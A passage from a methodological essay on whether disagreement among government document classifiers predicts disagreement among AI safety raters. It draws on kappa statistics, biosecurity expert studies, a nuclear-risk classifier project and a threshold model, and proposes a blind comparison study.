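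Whether two pairs of reviewers show similar agreement can also depend on the coefficient. The two attorneys who reviewed the Clinton papers had nearly the same kappa as Mishra and colleagues' two raters, but a very different AC1.

Even a good match between two figures could be a coincidence. If officials' agreement predicts raters' agreement, raters should agree less on the subjects where officials agree less. Testing this requires figures for both groups on the same subjects, and those don't seem to exist.

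### Pattern

Researchers have measured some of the possible shared causes on one side only:

| Possible cause | Government records | AI outputs and online posts |
|---|---|---|
| Different thresholds | Measured in one pair of attorneys | Measured in several studies |
| Borderline items | Plausible | Measured, with mixed results |
| Missing context | Plausible | Measured effect on labels; unclear effect on agreement |
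| Rare labels | Lower kappa by arithmetic | Lower kappa by arithmetic |

Different thresholds are the best-supported explanation, since disagreements were one-sided both between the attorneys and between Mishra and colleagues' raters. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports an extreme case. Three experienced annotators agreed on 62% of texts in one round. In the next round, a newcomer replaced one of them and agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer marked 66.7% of texts as stigmatising, while the other two marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Even if the newcomer and the colleague who marked 30.0% had ranked every text in the same order, they could have agreed on at most 63% of texts.

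The evidence on borderline items is harder to interpret, partly because identifying them by their average score is circular. If half the raters call a text harmful and half call it safe, its average score falls in the middle, so texts with middling scores will look contentious whatever the cause. A fair test has to identify borderline items in some other way, as Ferrao and colleagues did with text classifiers.

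Raters tend to split between neighbouring labels. When Ford and colleagues' raters disagreed, they usually differed by one step on the harm scale, most often between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a collection of social media posts. Raters disagreed on 48.7% of 15,383 posts, and in a separate test set, 42.6% of the disputed posts divided raters only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

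But dangerous subjects aren't always easy to judge. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts who rated AI answers about mental health disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about ADHD. They also disagreed more about high-severity cases than moderate ones. The researchers suggest that clinicians tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive an answer should be. If officials behave like these clinicians, they might disagree about some of the most sensitive cables. No one has published a test of this, even on the cables that the State Department's program left undecided.

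Rare labels are a different kind of link between officials and raters, because they lower kappa without making anyone disagree more. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), five language models gave all 320 prompts in one subset the same label, and the reported kappa was 1.000. In another subset, the majority label was the same for all 473 prompts, and kappa was −0.001. Two or three stray labels among more than 2,000 would be enough to produce that figure. Rare labels also lowered the British assessors' kappas, but this similarity comes from the formula and is not evidence that officials disagree among themselves for the same reasons raters do.

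*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) reviews evidence that raters seldom receive much context and that their labels change when they do. For example, raters judged hate speech differently when they were told the probable race of a post's author. Missing context is a plausible cause of disagreement among officials too, but nobody appears to have compared their agreement with and without it.

Even among raters, causes found in one group don't always hold in another. *Who and What?* randomly divided more than 4,000 raters of online comments into two groups with similar backgrounds. It then looked for rater traits, comment features, and combinations of the two that predicted toxicity scores. Only about half of the effects appeared in both groups, although both used the same guidelines and the same pool of comments. A partial match between officials and raters might therefore be the most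 we can expect.

### The nearest cases to a shared set of texts

Larooij and Graus asked two language models simply whether sentences from the Clinton papers, which lawyers had already labelled, were deliberative. Judging by the published precision and recall, one model flagged about 19% of the sentences and the other about 42%, compared with 29% for the lawyers. Large threshold differences can therefore arise on official documents too, but the models were applying a rule about internal advice, not giving safety labels.

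Officials have also helped an AI developer recognise dangerous conversations. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, spent a year testing Claude models. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, written so that the agency could share it outside classified channels. Anthropic turned the list into a text classifier and tested it on invented prompts, some harmful and some benign (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). NNSA staff checked that the results matched the expected labels.

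When Anthropic announced the project in August 2025, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the classifier flagged none of the benign prompts but missed 5.2% of the harmful ones. Anthropic put overall accuracy at 96.2%. If all these figures describe the same test, about 73% of the prompts were harmful, and kappa between the classifier and the expected labels was about 0.91. This kappa doesn't measure agreement between people, and neither organisation has reported how often two officials, or an official and an Anthropic employee, disagreed about a prompt. If several people from each side had labelled the prompts separately, the project would have been a small test of whether the prompts that divided one group also divided the other.

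Real conversations were less clear than the invented ones. The classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless because it had more context.

### Experts on hazardous biology

Experts in biological risk make a judgement much like an official's, because both estimate what someone could do with a piece of knowledge. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess four real projects from a student competition. Participants could choose how many projects to assess, so each project received 8 to 11 expert reviews.

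On two of the projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. The experts also decided whether to recommend each of eight precautions, from extra training to stopping the project. Two randomly chosen experts agreed on about 60% of these decisions. Experts recommended about 30% of the precautions on average, and two people who each recommended 30% at random would agree 58% of the time. Kappa was therefore about 0.05, lower than any figure in the table of officials and raters.

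The researchers looked for projects that were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous, and several reviewers complained that they had too little information, so agreement on ordinary projects would probably be higher. But institutions most need review committees for borderline projects, and a committee's verdict may depend on who happens to be on it. Two of the eight experts who assessed one project wanted to stop it. Greene and colleagues calculate that a committee of five drawn from such experts would have a 24% chance of including no one who wanted to stop the project.

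The students' ratings were higher on average (2.93 compared with 2.32) but no more varied than the experts'. The largest gap between the groups, 1.7 points, was on a project to produce a substance that is illegal in many countries. The researchers suspect that the groups differed over whether illegal drugs counted as a misuse risk, in which case the gap would come from an unclear rule. Of all published studies, this one comes closest to the design needed for officials and raters, because two groups judged the same material. However, four projects are far too few to show whether those that divide one group also divide the other.

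Agreement looks very different when the rule refers to a list. In *SciHazard* (2026), domain experts and a committee of language models scored the hazard of 360 scientific questions, and weighted kappa between them was 0.96. Part of each hazard score came from looking up whether a substance was legally regulated, much as an official looks up a subject in a classification guide. None of Greene and colleagues' projects involved anything on the official lists, so the lists couldn't help their reviewers. But the 0.96 compares the models with the experts and doesn't show how well the experts agreed with one another.

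Other projects produce expert labels without recording the disagreement behind them. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts wrote 542 biology prompts, sorted by whether a model should answer them. Each prompt needed consensus approval after three rounds of review. The paper doesn't report how many prompts failed to reach consensus, though those prompts could have shown where experts disagree about what a model should answer.

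### A simple model of a label

Suppose that a group of judges perceives an amount of harm h in a text. Each judge has a threshold t and makes a random error e. The judge labels the text "protect" or "unsafe" when

h + e > t

If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

P = Φ((h − t) / σ)

P is the probability of that label, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the distance from the threshold into a probability. Two judges with the same threshold disagree with probability 2P(1 − P), which is 50% for a text at the threshold, 27% for a text one σ away and 4% for a text two σ away.

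If one judge's threshold is one σ higher than the other's, the two disagree on 57% of texts midway between the thresholds, and in five out of six of these cases only the judge with the lower threshold objects. The Clinton papers showed this kind of lopsided split. Kim and colleagues' prompt ratings also fit the model, since the raters ranked the categories of harm almost identically despite their different thresholds.

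The model also shows how a test of items could mislead. Suppose officials and raters perceive the same harm in every text, but every rater's threshold is two σ higher than every official's. Two officials would disagree half the time about a text at the officials' threshold, while two raters would disagree only 4% of the time. For a text at the raters' threshold, these rates would be reversed. A researcher who compared only the labels would conclude that the two groups find different texts difficult, even though they perceive the same harm in each. Judges should therefore give a harm score as well as a label.

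Some disagreement doesn't fit the model. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) describe posts that split raters between the two ends of a scale. Three raters gave a joke linking Donald Trump, fake news and April Fools' Day the lowest possible rating, three gave it the highest, and none chose a rating in between. Random error around a shared perception would usually produce some middle ratings, so some raters probably saw an insult and others political satire.

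### A study that would test all three senses

Souza and colleagues called for blind testing of officials in 2016. Adding safety raters and AI outputs would extend that test to prediction. One version might work like this:

1. Researchers recruit 20 people who have classified or reviewed government documents and 20 experienced safety raters.
2. Everyone judges 200 declassified cables and 200 AI outputs, without seeing the original labels or anyone else's answers. The researchers remove security markings from the cables and leave out any AI output with dangerous technical detail.
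3. For each text, judges score the harm that release would do from 0 to 100, then decide whether to withhold it.
4. Half of each group follows its usual rules, meaning the executive order for officials and a developer's safety policy for raters. The other half follows a single set of instructions written for both kinds of text.
5. Half of the texts, chosen at random for each judge, come with a short note on the background.
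6. Several weeks later, each judge sees 40 of the texts again.

Every text would then have judgements from ten officials and ten raters under each set of rules. The researchers would use the background notes to test the effect of missing context, and the repeated texts to help separate random error from lasting differences. To test the effect of borderline texts without circularity, they could use text classifiers to choose borderline cases for a third of the texts and pick the rest from clearer cases.

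The shared instructions matter because wording alone can change agreement a lot. In *HarmPot* (2024), three annotators judged how much offline harm a social media post might cause, a forecast rather like an official's. Their agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.53 after researchers revised the categories and guidelines. The form of the question matters too. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* cites an experiment in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than that it had the features the code described. If officials decided whether a rule applied while raters only looked for certain content, the two groups could differ for that reason alone.

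Serving officials would bring current habits but might need permission to take part. Former officials would be easier to recruit, though their standards may be out of date. Both groups would know how the events in the cables turned out, which the original drafters did not. The notes could include an instruction to judge each cable as of its date, but people find it hard to ignore what they know.

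### Correcting for unreliable measures

To test whether the texts that divide officials also divide raters, researchers would score each text for disagreement within each group, then correlate the two sets of scores. With ten judges in a group, chance affects the scores considerably, and another ten officials would disagree about somewhat different texts. Reliability measures how closely the scores would match those from a new panel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Low reliability pulls the observed correlation towards zero.

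The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose that the observed correlation is 0.30, with reliabilities of 0.5 for officials and 0.6 for raters:

corrected correlation = 0.30 / √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.30 / 0.548 ≈ 0.55

A correlation that looks weak could therefore reflect a fairly strong relationship, and an observed 0.30 wouldn't be unusual. When Zhang and Çöltekin trained programs to predict how much raters would disagree about new posts from the same dataset, the correlations between predicted and measured disagreement were between 0.29 and 0.45. Most of those posts had only about four or five ratings, so chance in the measured disagreement is probably part of the reason the correlations weren't higher.

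The correction also widens the confidence interval. With 200 texts, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.42, which becomes 0.31 to 0.77 after correction. The corrected interval should be wider still because the reliabilities are estimates too. Larger panels would reduce the measurement error itself. If the Spearman-Brown formula applies, doubling both panels would raise the reliabilities to 0.67 and 0.75, and the expected observed correlation would rise from 0.30 to 0.39.

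### Which results would count

| Sense of prediction | Supporting result | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Subjects on which officials agree less are also those on which raters agree less | Agreement varies by subject in both groups, but the variations are unrelated |
| Pattern | Borderline texts and missing notes lower agreement by similar amounts in both groups | A cause has a clear effect in one group and almost none in the other |
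| Items | The corrected correlation's whole confidence interval is above 0.3 | The whole interval is below 0.3 |

The 0.3 cut-off is arbitrary, so the researchers should choose a value before they collect data. They should also calculate the correlation separately for cables and for AI outputs. If both groups found the AI outputs harder to judge, the correlation across all 400 texts could be strong even if one group's disagreements didn't predict the other's within either set.

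Harm scores would help explain a negative result. If officials and raters gave the texts similar scores, but the texts that caused disagreement within each group were different, the cause could be a difference in thresholds. Moving one group's threshold might then make both groups disagree about the same texts. If their harm scores were also unrelated, the groups would be worried about different dangers.

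The result might also depend on the instructions. If the same texts divided both groups only under the shared rules, disagreement among officials in their normal work would still be a poor guide to disagreement among raters in theirs. If the same texts also divided both groups under their usual rules, that would be stronger evidence, because those rules define harm differently.
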